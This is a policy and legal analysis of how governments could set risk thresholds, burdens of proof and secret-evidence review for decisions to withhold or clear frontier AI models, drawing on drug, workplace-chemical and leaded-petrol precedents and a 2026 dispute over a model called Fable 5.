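Decision theory offers a simple way to set the level of risk. Let *p* be the probability that a model's release will cause serious harm, *W* the cost of wrongly withholding a safe model, and *R* the cost of wrongly releasing a dangerous one. If officials release the model, the expected cost is *p* × *R*. If they withhold it, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *W*. Withholding is cheaper when

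*p* > *W* / (*W* + *R*).

If a wrongful release is 49 times as harmful as a wrongful withholding, then *W* = 1, *R* = 49 and the threshold is 1/50, or 2%. For a model with a 3% risk, the expected harm is 1.47 from release and 0.97 from withholding, so officials should withhold it. For a model with a 1% risk, the figures are 0.49 and 0.99, so they should release it.

If releasing a dangerous model and delaying a safe one are equally bad, the threshold for withholding a model is a 50% probability of harm. A developer who insists that the government prove that harm is probable therefore assumes, perhaps unknowingly, that releasing a dangerous model is no worse than delaying a safe one.

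The main difficulty is that people disagree about the values of *R* and *W*. If *R* is 499, the threshold falls to 0.2%, and if it is 9, the threshold rises to 10%. Somebody who thinks a model might end civilisation could set *R* so high that officials should never release anything. People disagree about *W* because it includes the harm to defenders who go without the model as well as the developer's lost sales. Nobody has a dependable way to measure *p* either.

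The rule also assumes that officials must either release a model fully or withhold it for good. Suppose they can instead limit it to vetted users, with a loss of 0.3 if the model is safe and 5 if it is dangerous. At a 2% risk, full release and withholding each have an expected loss of 0.98, while limited release has an expected loss of about 0.39. With these figures, limited release is the best choice for any risk between about 0.7% and 12%. Officials limited access in a similar way for GPT-5.6, and for Mythos 5 in late June.

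A short delay also does less harm than a ban, and testers may learn something in the meantime. However, the delay needs an end date. When Lutnick imposed controls "until further notice", nobody could tell how much harm they would do.

### Three older laws

American law has set the four choices differently for new drugs, workplace chemicals and fuel additives.

| | New drugs | Workplace chemicals | Lead in petrol |
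|---|---|---|---|
| Level of risk | Any risk that leaves the drug not shown to be safe | A significant risk | A significant risk, judged by both likelihood and severity |
| Standard of proof | Controlled studies that the drug works, and adequate tests of safety | More likely than not that the risk is significant (three justices' view) | A reasoned assessment, without proof of actual harm |
| Burden of proof | On the maker | On the agency | On the agency |
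| Standard of review | Substantial evidence | Substantial evidence | Arbitrary or capricious |

### New drugs

To get a new drug approved in the United States, its maker must supply "substantial evidence" that it works (21 U.S.C. 355(d)). The statute defines this as evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts. According to the FDA's *Adequate and well-controlled studies*, these studies are meant to separate a drug's effect from other influences, such as the placebo effect or biased observation.

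"Substantial evidence" in that section covers only whether the drug works. On safety, officials must refuse a drug if the tests show that it is unsafe, if the tests "do not show" that it is safe, or if the officials have too little information to tell. The maker therefore loses when the evidence on safety is unclear. The same statute also uses "substantial evidence" in a second sense, as the standard of review, which sets how much support an official's findings need to survive an appeal.

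Part of this would carry over to AI, since researchers can run controlled studies of how much a model helps its users. But a drug trial also measures harm, because doctors can count side effects among patients who agreed to take the risk. Researchers could not ethically measure a dangerous model's harm this way, because they would have to give the model to criminals and count the attacks.

The FDA also judges a drug's safety under the conditions of use on its label. A general-purpose model has no equivalent set of conditions, since one customer may use it to summarise contracts and another to look for flaws in a bank's software. If Congress copied drug law's wording on safety word for word, officials might have to refuse every frontier model, because evaluations may be unable to prove that safeguards work. Some people would welcome that result, but legislators should choose it openly rather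 than bring it about by copying a phrase from drug law.

The rules for drugs already on sale are a better model. As with animal drugs, officials can withdraw an approval after notice and a hearing. In an "imminent hazard", the Secretary may suspend the approval immediately but cannot delegate that decision. The maker then gets an expedited hearing. The order must state the findings behind it. Lutnick signed the Anthropic letter himself but stated no findings and offered no hearing.

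### Benzene in the workplace

In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit on benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Studies had linked leukaemia to heavy benzene exposure, but OSHA had no direct evidence of leukaemia at 10 parts per million. It assumed that no level of a cancer-causing substance is safe unless somebody proves otherwise, and it set the limit as low as it thought industry could manage.

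The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980 by five votes to four, without a majority opinion. Justice Stevens, writing for four justices on this point, reasoned that "safe" does not mean free of risk, so OSHA first had to find that the existing limit left workers with a significant risk. He wrote that if a drink of chlorinated water has a one in a billion chance of causing a fatal cancer, the risk is clearly not significant. But if regularly breathing petrol vapour that is 2% benzene has a one in a thousand chance of being fatal, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant.

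Stevens left the agency to judge where in the millionfold gap between these examples a risk became significant, and said that the test was not "a mathematical straitjacket". In a part of the opinion that only two other justices joined, he added that OSHA had to show that a significant risk was "at least more likely than not". OSHA therefore had to show a more than 50% chance that the risk was significant, although the risk itself could be as low as 0.1%.

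An industry witness had estimated that the old limit would cause at most two deaths among 30,000 workers every six years. Over a 45-year career, each worker's risk of death would be about 1 in 2,000, half the risk in Stevens's second example. OSHA might have been able to defend its limit on that basis, but it never found that the risk was significant. Regulators elsewhere seem to have used a similar figure. Sadowitz mentions an earlier survey which found that they regulated risks of 1 in 1,000 fairly consistently, while population size and the cost of control affected their decisions about smaller risks.

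OSHA treated any exposure to a carcinogen as unsafe, much as David Sacks treated any bypass to a cyberweapon as serious. Under Stevens's test, officials would have had to find that the particular bypass in Fable created a significant risk. Anthropic publicly said it wanted something similar, a statutory process "grounded in technical facts" that would let the government block unsafe models, according to Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026).

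A significant risk is harder to find for AI than for benzene, because OSHA had deaths to count. One study had found seven fatal leukaemias among 748 workers, when researchers would have expected 1.4. OSHA's difficulty was estimating the risk of light exposure from data on heavy exposure. Officials who fear an AI catastrophe must extrapolate from a simulated network or ordinary crime to a more severe event that has never happened.

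Stevens allowed for some of this uncertainty by writing that OSHA could use cautious assumptions if reputable scientific opinion supported them, even at the risk of protecting workers too much. He also suggested that OSHA could set a moderate limit and test workers exposed to lower levels, so that it would learn if the limit was too high. The equivalent for a model on the developer's servers is to allow a release and monitor for misuse. This approach would not work for published weights, because nobody can recall them.

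### Lead in petrol

The D.C. Circuit's decision in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976) is the most useful precedent for acting before anyone is hurt. A statute let the EPA regulate fuel additives that "will endanger" public health, and the agency ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol. It could not isolate the harm from car exhausts, because people also absorb lead from food, and some children absorb it from old paint. The manufacturers argued that the EPA had to prove actual harm, or at least show that harm was probable.

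Five of the nine judges disagreed. Judge Skelly Wright pointed out that a hurricane can endanger a town even if it ends up missing it. He reasoned that danger combines probability and severity, so a small risk of a great harm can justify regulation just as a large risk of a lesser harm can. He wrote that the risk needed to justify regulation is "inversely proportional to the harm to be avoided". This is close to the decision rule above, in which doubling *R* roughly halves the threshold when *R* is much larger than *W*.

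Wright also distinguished facts from predictions. Courts require findings on factual questions, but for policy choices and predictions they require "adequate reasons and explanations". An official would not have to prove that criminals will use a model against hospitals next year, but she would have to explain why she expects it. Whether the model completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack is a factual question, so she could not defend a miscount as a prediction.

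Two other parts of the case are relevant to the argument that withholding Fable was pointless because other models could do the same things. The manufacturers argued that the EPA could act only if lead in petrol was dangerous by itself. The court allowed the EPA to consider what petrol added to the lead people absorbed from other sources, and an official could similarly consider what one more capable model adds to the danger from models already available. But the statute also required the EPA, before prohibiting an additive, to find that the likely replacement would not be as harmful. An AI law with a similar duty would require officials to consider whether customers would switch to a model with weaker safeguards.

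Of the three precedents, *Ethyl* is the best suited to a catastrophe that nobody can test for, because it does not require past victims. Its weakness is that a frightening enough scenario could justify almost any restriction, because if *R* is enormous, the threshold falls to a probability that no tester can distinguish from zero. Requiring a finding of significant risk, as in the benzene case, is a sensible limit.

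An earlier case that Wright discussed, *Reserve Mining v. EPA* (1975), suggests another limit. A company was dumping asbestos-like waste into Lake Superior, the source of several towns' drinking water. Under an "acceptable but unproved medical theory," swallowing the waste might cause cancer. The court ordered the company to stop within a reasonable time rather than immediately. By the same reasoning, weak evidence might justify a staged release of an AI model but not a worldwide shutdown.

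### What judges leave to officials

The standard of review often determines whether the standard of evidence matters in court. *Baltimore Gas v. NRDC* (1983) concerned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's assessment of the environmental effects of nuclear reactors. The Commission had assumed that permanently buried waste would release no radiation, which nobody could test over thousands of years. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the assumption and wrote that judges should generally be "at [their] most deferential" when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science".

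Government lawyers defending an AI decision would quote that passage, but the commission had done much to earn the Court's deference. It had made the assumption for a limited purpose, openly discussed the uncertainty, and deliberately overestimated other releases to compensate. The record contained more than 1,100 pages of prepared testimony and 1,200 pages of oral hearings. The Court also distinguished predictions from "simple findings of fact". An official who relied on a short letter without test results could not expect the same deference.

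This kind of deference also protects decisions to clear a model. The commission's assumption made reactors easier to license, and the environmental group lost. Deference also gives officials a reason to present a value judgment as a scientific prediction. If an official writes only that experts consider a model's risk unacceptable, a judge cannot tell whether the experts think harm is likely or just have a low tolerance for it. A law could require officials to state separately how large they estimate the risk to be and how much risk they consider acceptable.

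Judges defer less to agencies on what a statute means. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended the practice of accepting an agency's reading of a statute simply because the text was ambiguous. But the Court noted that the Administrative Procedure Act requires deference on "agency policymaking and factfinding", according to The Regulatory Review's *The End of the Chevron Era* (2024).

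Under an AI law, a judge would therefore decide for herself whether "serious harm" includes the theft of trade secrets, but she would largely defer to officials on how likely a particular model is to cause such harm. The judges in *Ethyl* gave "great deference" to the EPA's reading of "will endanger", though they also thought it was correct. A court could no longer give an agency's reading that deference. Congress can avoid some of this uncertainty by defining the important terms or expressly giving an agency the power to define them.

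### Numbers, lists and open standards

Legislators also have to decide how to state the level of risk. Aviation regulators expect catastrophic failures of aircraft systems to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, and they can compare this figure with component tests and the record of real flights. For medical devices, the FDA considers the likelihood of a malfunction, the likelihood that it will harm a patient and the number of patients exposed, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The equivalents for a model might be the chance that a jailbreak works, the chance that the user then causes harm, and the number of users who try. Testers can estimate the first at least roughly, but they know very little about the other two.

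Supporters of numerical thresholds say they make developers' promises easier to check. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. But people can arrive at completely different risk estimates. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has described a scenario in which rapid AI development carries a 75% probability of catastrophe, which falls to about 40% once outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses these figures as illustrations and stresses that they are judgments. Under a 2% threshold, someone who accepted even the 40% figure would probably withhold most new frontier models, while someone who thought catastrophe very unlikely would release nearly all of them.

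Listed capabilities are easier to test. For example, a law might cover any model that can take over a corporate network without human help. Developers have used similar lists in their own safety policies. An Anthropic policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* allowed the company to deploy a model that was "sufficiently far away" from the listed thresholds, or one that had crossed a threshold but had the required safeguards. The chief executive and one other officer decided what counted as sufficient, so applying even this list depended on an open-ended judgment. Lists also go out of date, and they don't cover dangers that nobody thought to include.

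An open standard, such as "unacceptable risk", can cover risks that lawmakers did not foresee. Rozenshtein reports that Amodei has proposed letting the government block models found, "in light of third-party assessment, to present unacceptable risks". But an open standard gives developers little idea of what they must do to pass, and it makes favouritism harder to detect. Amodei himself asked for protection against arbitrary decisions.

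The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* calls for published criteria, including the capabilities that trigger a review and a severity threshold that separates "a patchable bug from a national-security emergency". Such a threshold would have addressed the main dispute in June. Under a reasonable compromise, officials would use a published list to decide which models to review and an open standard of risk to decide what happens to them. They would include their probability estimate in their reasons.

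Any of these standards would need regular updates. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that a licensing agency must support its criteria with evidence, apply them consistently and have a reasonable basis for failing a model. It adds that the agency would normally have to consult the public on new criteria, though exceptions for military, foreign-affairs or emergency matters might apply. It also calls for frequent revision, which is hard to combine with public consultation. OpenAI's proposed federal framework doesn't solve this problem. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the framework describes how it would override state laws in far more detail than it describes measurement methods and threshold definitions.

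### Safety cases

Many researchers want developers to write a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. A developer usually writes it before a major decision, and an independent reviewer checks it. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

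A simple safety case argues that a model lacks a dangerous ability. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that Britain's AI Security Institute helped sketch one for cyberattacks. The developer might claim that the model cannot take over a defended network, cite its failures in tests, and explain why the tests would have revealed the ability. Once a model succeeds at the tests, this argument no longer works, and the developer must argue instead that its safeguards will hold.

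A safety case would help a court because each claim comes with its evidence, so the judge can see which step the parties dispute. It also gives the work to the developer, which knows the model best. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which draws on aviation certification, recommends specifying in advance what evidence will show compliance and why it is enough. It also recommends that whoever deploys a system bear the burden of showing that the original approval is still valid. This would be valuable for AI models, whose safeguards often change after testing. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) proposes a safety case for every major release and would rely partly on lawsuits to encourage developers to produce them, since American courts can treat voluntary standards as evidence of reasonable care.

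However, developers may not be able to write a convincing safety case in time. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) cites an estimate that frontier companies have less than a 20% chance of producing safety cases that give high assurance, and are unlikely to pause if they fail. The paper proposes adding safety cases to companies' policies only after developers have published their first ones, but this would let developers postpone the duty by publishing nothing. A better approach is for the law to require less assurance for more limited releases. For example, a developer could make a modest case for releasing a model to 50 vetted companies and a stronger one for releasing it to everybody.

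### Who should carry the burden?

Safety cases put the burden on developers, but an article in War on the Rocks, a national-security publication, argues that the government should bear it throughout. The article calls on Congress to create a body to evaluate models and, separately, a narrow emergency power subject to written determinations, strict time limits, proportionality and judicial review. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) proposes combining the two approaches. The government would set binding safety standards on a fixed cycle and examine developers against them, and could still issue emergency orders, subject to prompt court review.

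The burden of proof can depend on the stage, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Under drug law, a company must show that a new product is safe, but officials must find an imminent hazard before they suspend one immediately. A similar rule for AI would have required the government to justify the sudden removal of Fable, and Anthropic would still have had to explain its safeguards before launch.

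Placing a heavy burden of proof on the government can also be dangerous. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that demanding too much evidence before regulating can lead to the systematic neglect of some risks. It notes that people used calls for evidence to delay action on tobacco and fossil fuels, and concludes that regulators should first help people find and study the risks of AI. This is a strong argument for making developers test their models and disclose the results, but a weaker one for letting officials withhold a model on thin evidence.

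Congress could take account of both concerns by requiring a higher standard of proof for longer holds. It might let officials hold back a model for 14 days on reasonable suspicion, and for longer only if they show that a significant risk is more likely than not. Under this rule, Lutnick would have had to meet the higher standard on June 26 or let Fable return.

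## How can a decision be checked when its reasons are secret?

An official can claim to have met any standard of evidence if nobody outside the government may read what she relied on. But some of that evidence should stay secret, at least for a while.

A published jailbreak prompt helps attackers until the developer fixes the flaw, and a list of unfixed flaws that a model found in hospital software would be more dangerous. Scale AI, which built a chemistry test with CAISI, withheld its data so that models could not learn the questions in advance, as its policy chief explained in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Developers also share unreleased models and customer lists on the understanding that competitors won't see them, and in a voluntary system they can stop sharing if officials are careless.

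These reasons justify keeping certain facts from certain people. Officials have to keep a jailbreak from attackers, but the developer needs to know what it is to fix it. In June 2026 Anthropic complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and within a day David Sacks described the bypass in general terms on X. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark used to test models. But he saw "no good reason to hide how the program works", according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026).

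### The wind farms near the Navy's airspace

The leading American case on secret reasons is *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014). In March 2012 Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese citizens, bought four companies developing wind farms in northern Oregon. The sites lay in or near restricted airspace that the Navy used for training. Ralls did not notify the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) before the purchase. CFIUS is a group of agencies that reviews foreign purchases for security risks.

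The committee opened a review that summer and ordered Ralls to stop building and stay off the sites. Ralls answered its questions and gave a presentation, but nobody told the company what the concern was. In September President Obama announced that he had "credible evidence" that Ralls might threaten national security, but he did not disclose it. He ordered the company to sell the wind farms within 90 days and remove its equipment.

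Ralls sued, claiming that the government had taken its property without due process. The government replied that Ralls had accepted the risk by buying before a review. The D.C. Circuit disagreed, because Ralls fully owned the companies under state law once the purchase closed, and the chance that the President would later undo it did not make the property less protected.

To decide how much process Ralls should have received, the judges weighed the company's loss, the risk of a mistake, the value of further safeguards and the government's interest in security. The government pointed out that Ralls had presented its case to the committee. But Ralls could not address concerns it had never heard, so the presentation did little to prevent a mistake. The court held that security justified withholding classified evidence, but that the company was entitled to notice of the action, access to the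 unclassified evidence behind it and a chance to rebut that evidence.

Ralls's victory was limited. The court sent the case back so that Ralls could see the unclassified evidence, but it did not question the President's judgment about the danger or order the government to disclose anything classified. The two sides settled in 2015.

Under *Ralls*, Anthropic would have had a good claim to see the Amazon report before Lutnick acted. The report was apparently not classified, since Anthropic later gave it to an outside reviewer. The government would have replied that there was no time to share it and that Anthropic had lost no property. It would have relied on a 1904 case about imported tea, in which the Supreme Court wrote that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. Anthropic could have answered that it owned the models and had lost its American sales too.

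The case would help less with a future decision based on the benchmarks in Executive Order 14409, because the order classifies the benchmarking process. If nearly all the evidence is classified, a right to see the unclassified part reveals little. The case also wouldn't help a hospital that objects to a clearance, because due process protects people from whom the government takes something, and clearing a model takes nothing from the hospital.

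### When only the judge sees the evidence

A judge can sometimes read classified material without showing it to the other side. Lawyers call this *ex parte* evidence. American courts treat it as an exception to the rule that both sides see all the evidence, but Congress has authorised it in several security laws, including the one that now governs CFIUS cases.

Two Saudi pilots lost their American licences after officials decided they were security risks. The pilots learned almost nothing about the reasons. In *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), the D.C. Circuit read the classified file and upheld the decision.

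A judge who reads such a file can notice that it contains no test results, but she is much less likely to notice that the testers ran too few attempts or chose a strange scoring rule, because nobody is there to tell her. A judge who read only the government's file on Fable might never have learned that eight other models had produced the same demonstration, which was Anthropic's best argument.

The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, has asked the government to do more. In *Al Haramain v. Treasury* (2012), the Treasury had frozen the assets of an Oregon charity it accused of supporting terrorism. The judges held that the Treasury should have considered giving the charity an unclassified summary of the evidence or letting a lawyer with a security clearance see it. But they also decided that this failure had not affected the outcome, so the charity gained little from winning the point.

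Lawyers with security clearances would be a practical solution for AI companies, some of which already do classified work. The Pentagon, for example, had given Anthropic a high security clearance before their dispute. But a lawyer would also need an engineer with a clearance, since she probably couldn't find a flaw in the test logs on her own.

### Taking the evidence out of the case

The government can also invoke the state-secrets privilege, which removes evidence from a case altogether. The Supreme Court recognised the privilege in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), a case about an Air Force bomber that crashed in Georgia while testing secret equipment. The widows of three civilians on board asked for the accident report. The Court let the Air Force withhold it without a judge reading it, because there was a "reasonable danger" that the report would expose military secrets.

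The Supreme Court upheld the Air Force's secrecy claim without knowing what was in the report. The families obtained the report about half a century later. It described maintenance failures and, they said, contained no secrets. A federal appeals court refused to treat the Air Force's claim as a fraud, partly because details about the aircraft might have been sensitive at the time.

The privilege also restricts the government, which cannot use the evidence either. If Commerce lawyers invoked it to keep a jailbreak secret, they couldn't then rely on the jailbreak to justify withholding the model. But a judge may dismiss a case if she cannot decide it fairly without the secret evidence. The order to withhold the model would then stay in force, which would hurt the developer more than the government.

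### What the Supreme Court did with the TikTok file

In 2024 Congress passed a law that would effectively ban TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, gave up control by January 19, 2025. TikTok challenged the law under the First Amendment. The government filed classified evidence that neither the company nor its lawyers could read.

The Supreme Court upheld the law in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025) and said it had relied only on the public record. Justice Gorsuch wrote separately that he was pleased with this choice, because secret evidence in court raises "obvious constitutional concerns". The Court did not decide whether it could have used the classified file, so the case does not forbid other judges from using classified evidence.

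The government could win without the file because it could show publicly that TikTok collected data on about 170 million Americans and that Chinese law can require companies to assist intelligence agencies. The justices gave considerable weight to its predictions about how China might use the data. Lutnick could not have defended the Fable letter this way on June 12, because he had published no findings and the letter contained no reasons.

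Disclosing the record can also hurt the government's case. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the government had to produce emails between the company's chief executive and the official negotiating with him. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* reported that Judge Lin then said the record had "gotten worse for the government". She later found that continued talks about using Mythos for sensitive work were inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. If officials had shown her only a classified summary of that fear, she would have had much less evidence to compare it with.

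### An advocate who cannot talk to her client

Britain tries to make secret hearings less one-sided by appointing special advocates, who are barristers with security clearance. It introduced them in 1997 for deportation cases, after the European Court of Human Rights criticised its use of secret evidence, and Parliament extended them to civil cases generally in 2013. (The EU's General Court has a procedure of its own for secret security evidence.)

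The government's lawyers and the special advocate attend the closed part of the hearing, while the affected person and his own lawyers wait outside. The special advocate can argue for more disclosure and challenge the evidence that stays secret. She can talk freely with the affected person until she reads the secret material. After that, she normally needs the court's permission to communicate with him about the case.

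The main objection to using a special advocate is that the excluded party cannot instruct the advocate on evidence it has never seen. Suppose the government alleges in a closed hearing that Fable wrote dangerous code in response to a certain request. An Anthropic engineer might know at once that a cheaper model does the same thing, but the special advocate can't ask the engineer.

British judges have partly accepted this objection. In a 2009 case about terrorism suspects under strict curfews, the House of Lords held that each suspect had to be told enough of the allegations to instruct his advocate effectively. Two years later the Supreme Court declined to extend that rule to an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance. A company might be told no more than the officer was, since it would have lost sales rather than liberty.

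Special advocates would probably work better in disputes over AI tests than in intelligence cases. The evidence in an intelligence case may be an informant's account of a conversation, which nobody can repeat. If the dispute is about what a model does, a cleared expert could rerun the prompt on the same version and on competing models. American civil courts have no general system of special advocates, so Congress would have to create one, and it should let the advocate bring an expert and use the model.

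### The testing centre goes quiet

Litigation takes time, and most decisions never reach a court. Outsiders used to have some chance of checking the government's findings without a lawsuit, because CAISI published some of its assessments. It stopped publishing them in June 2026, about a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409.

Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was among the officials who gave the instruction, according to the Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times. The halt was to last while agencies carried out the order, and CAISI kept testing models internally. Officials also told CAISI to take down its announcement of the May agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Some in the administration saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more control over testing.

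The agencies reportedly completed the voluntary framework by August 1, but the halt seems to have continued. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. The centre, by then renamed, was still not publishing its research on November 8, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared the White House might change or suppress findings, while others thought the connection could bring the centre more money and influence.

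On November 24 the centre requested comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people do harmful things. Guidance on testing methods is useful to other laboratories, but it does not reveal how a particular model performed.

### A lawsuit for seven pages

On August 7, four days after the White House declined to publish the framework, the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested it under the Freedom of Information Act. It sent the same request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the export-control bureau. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which the government and companies coordinate repairs to software flaws. For each programme it sought the rules, the participants and the legal authority.

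Cairncross's office replied that it would need more than 20 days because its resources were limited. Protect Democracy sued on September 1 and stressed in its *Complaint* (2026) that it was asking for the procedure, not for classified information such as the classified benchmarks or thresholds. It also cited a White House official who had reportedly told journalists that the administration would not share the framework with everyone just because it was unclassified.

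The group also asked for a preliminary injunction. It wanted a judge to make the agencies finish their searches by September 15 and hand over the records, or justify withholding them, by September 30. Courts in Washington can order faster processing if a request concerns a pressing public matter and delay would harm an important interest. In Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), the group gave three reasons for urgency:

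- Congress had to decide whether to renew the legal protections on which GOLD EAGLE's information-sharing depended, and they were due to expire on September 30.
- New models were already going through the secret review, so the information could be out of date within weeks.
- State legislators, investors and independent testers had to make decisions of their own without knowing the federal rules.

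The second reason is the strongest because it does not depend on a particular vote. Judges have accepted similar arguments, for example about census records that would have been of little use after the count. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) lists Arthur Rothrock, whose company Legion had sued over Fable, among those who gave supporting statements.

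The two sides reached an agreement in September, as The Information reported, and the group narrowed its request. But on October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, claiming that all 60 pages were exempt. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a report by the small news site Bot Mutiny, includes the government's list of the records. As of November 6, the site had found no court ruling on the exemptions.

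The framework is seven pages long and dated July 31. The government claims that it is classified, protected by a cybersecurity law, and covered by privileges such as those for presidential communications and internal deliberation.

The classification claim is hard to reconcile with the White House official's remark. An agency may classify a record after someone requests it, but Executive Order 13526, the general order on classification, requires a senior official to direct this for each document individually. The White House official may also have spoken imprecisely, or the seven pages may contain some classified details. As the D.C. Circuit (2025) restated, courts accept an agency's sworn explanation if it is reasonably specific and nothing in the record contradicts it. The White House official's remark might count as a contradiction.

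The privilege for internal deliberation is a weak reason to withhold a finished document. The Supreme Court held in 1975 that agencies cannot use it to hide the rules they actually apply. The privilege for presidential communications is broader and can cover final documents. But in 2013 a federal judge in Washington refused to apply it to a presidential directive on foreign aid that had circulated widely in the government, and she warned against "secret law". Her decision does not bind other judges, but it fits this case fairly well because officials had even briefed companies on the framework.

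The government has a better case for withholding the other main group of records, 28 messages to AI laboratories, mostly emails, that identify the "trusted partners" cleared for early access. The government says it derived the names from confidential customer lists, which the law on commercial secrets may well protect. That protection would not justify withholding the criteria it used to choose the partners.

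Outsiders can learn something even from the list of withheld records. The messages begin on June 25, the day before OpenAI announced its limited release of GPT-5.6. The list does not name the laboratory, but its description of the messages suggests that officials were telling developers which partners they had cleared, not just receiving names. The list also shows that written records exist for some of these informal decisions. For legal authority, the government cited only a draft executive order from May. It may have had no separate legal analysis, or the search may have missed it.

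A judge can settle much of this by reading the 60 pages in private. She must also order the release of any part that officials can reasonably separate from the exempt material. The government says no such part exists, but that is hard to believe because Trump published an outline of the procedure in June.

### Who else can look inside?

Lutnick does not appear to have publicly answered the bipartisan letter about the Anthropic order that four House members sent him on June 18. Individual members can't force a reply. The House Foreign Affairs Committee got a few answers when Kessler testified in July.

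Committees have much stronger powers. The Export Control Reform Act requires the Commerce Department to share information it obtains under the Act with a committee with jurisdiction, if its chair or most senior minority member asks. In November the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, released licensing records showing that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If a committee can get those records, it can presumably get the evaluation that Kessler said lay behind the Fable order.

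Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and have promised many subpoenas when they take over in January 2027. Officials may resist for a long time. The House subpoenaed former White House counsel Don McGahn in 2019 and waited about two years for his testimony. Members also choose targets for political reasons, and they will be more interested in a decision that embarrasses the President than in a quiet clearance that turns out badly.

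Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal departments, are better placed to examine routine decisions. The Commerce Department's inspector general can read the files of CAISI and the export bureau and could check whether anyone had tested the Amazon finding before June 12. But no inspector general covers the White House offices that now shape the process. The President can also remove inspectors general, as Trump did with about 17 of them in January 2025.

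A panel of experts with security clearances could examine the science behind a decision. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body, reviewed classified files after Edward Snowden revealed that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. It reported in 2014 that it had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation, and it could publish that conclusion without exposing an intelligence source. An AI panel could similarly report that it had repeated a jailbreak and found the result no worse than what other models produce.

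The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund AI evaluators, partly because developers now choose many of their own assessors. Such a body could supply members for the panel, but Congress would still have to give the panel access to the evidence and protect its members from dismissal.

| Who checks | What they can see | What they can compel | What they cannot do |
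|---|---|---|---|
| Judge in a records lawsuit | The withheld records | Release of anything not exempt | Decide whether the model was safe enough |
| Congressional committee | Departmental records, including many secret ones | Documents and testimony, by subpoena | Enforce a subpoena quickly |
| Commerce inspector general | Files of CAISI and the export bureau | Documents from companies | Investigate the White House or reverse a decision |
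| Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor | Records of most agencies | Access to records, though it may have to sue | Reverse a decision |
| Cleared expert panel | Tests and models, if Congress provides access | Only what its statute allows | Reverse a decision, unless Congress says so |

An inspector general would be the quickest of these reviewers to establish what Commerce officials knew, but only an expert panel is likely to discover that a test was flawed. Congress could require both to report within 30 days of any order that withholds a model. Clearances are far more numerous and nobody complains about them, so the inspector general and the panel could examine a random sample each year.

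### What officials could safely publish

Officials can state five things about a decision without helping an attacker: its legal basis, the class of risk, the type of test, the threshold they applied and the conditions for lifting the decision. A notice for Fable might have read as follows, though the details here are invented.

> The Department restricts Fable 5 under 15 C.F.R. 744.22 because of a risk of cyberattacks. An outside company reported a way around the model's safeguards, and government testers reproduced it on the public version. We act when such a method lets attackers get substantially more help from a model than they could from other available models. We will lift the restriction when the method no longer works in repeated tests, and in any case after 14 days unless we publish a new finding.

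An attacker would learn from such a notice that a bypass exists, but not its wording. Sacks disclosed the bypass publicly the next day anyway. With the notice, Anthropic could have challenged the choice of regulation, supplied its comparison with eight other models and known what it had to fix. Mythos 5 would have needed a separate notice, which officials would have had trouble writing because the reported bypass did not concern that model.

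The threshold is the hardest part to publish, because a developer that knows the exact score might tune a model to finish just below it on the test without making it any less dangerous in use. Officials can reduce this risk by describing the threshold in words and keeping the questions secret. Sometimes the class of risk is also sensitive, for example if naming it would point to an unknown weakness in a particular weapon. Officials could then disclose that part only to a judge and a security-cleared panel, and set a date for publishing it.

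A clearance notice could be even shorter, because officials would only need to name the model version, the risks they tested for and the threshold the model stayed below. If a hospital's security manager saw that nobody had tested the model against networks like hers, she would know to prepare before its release.

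## What review do the EU, the UK and China provide?

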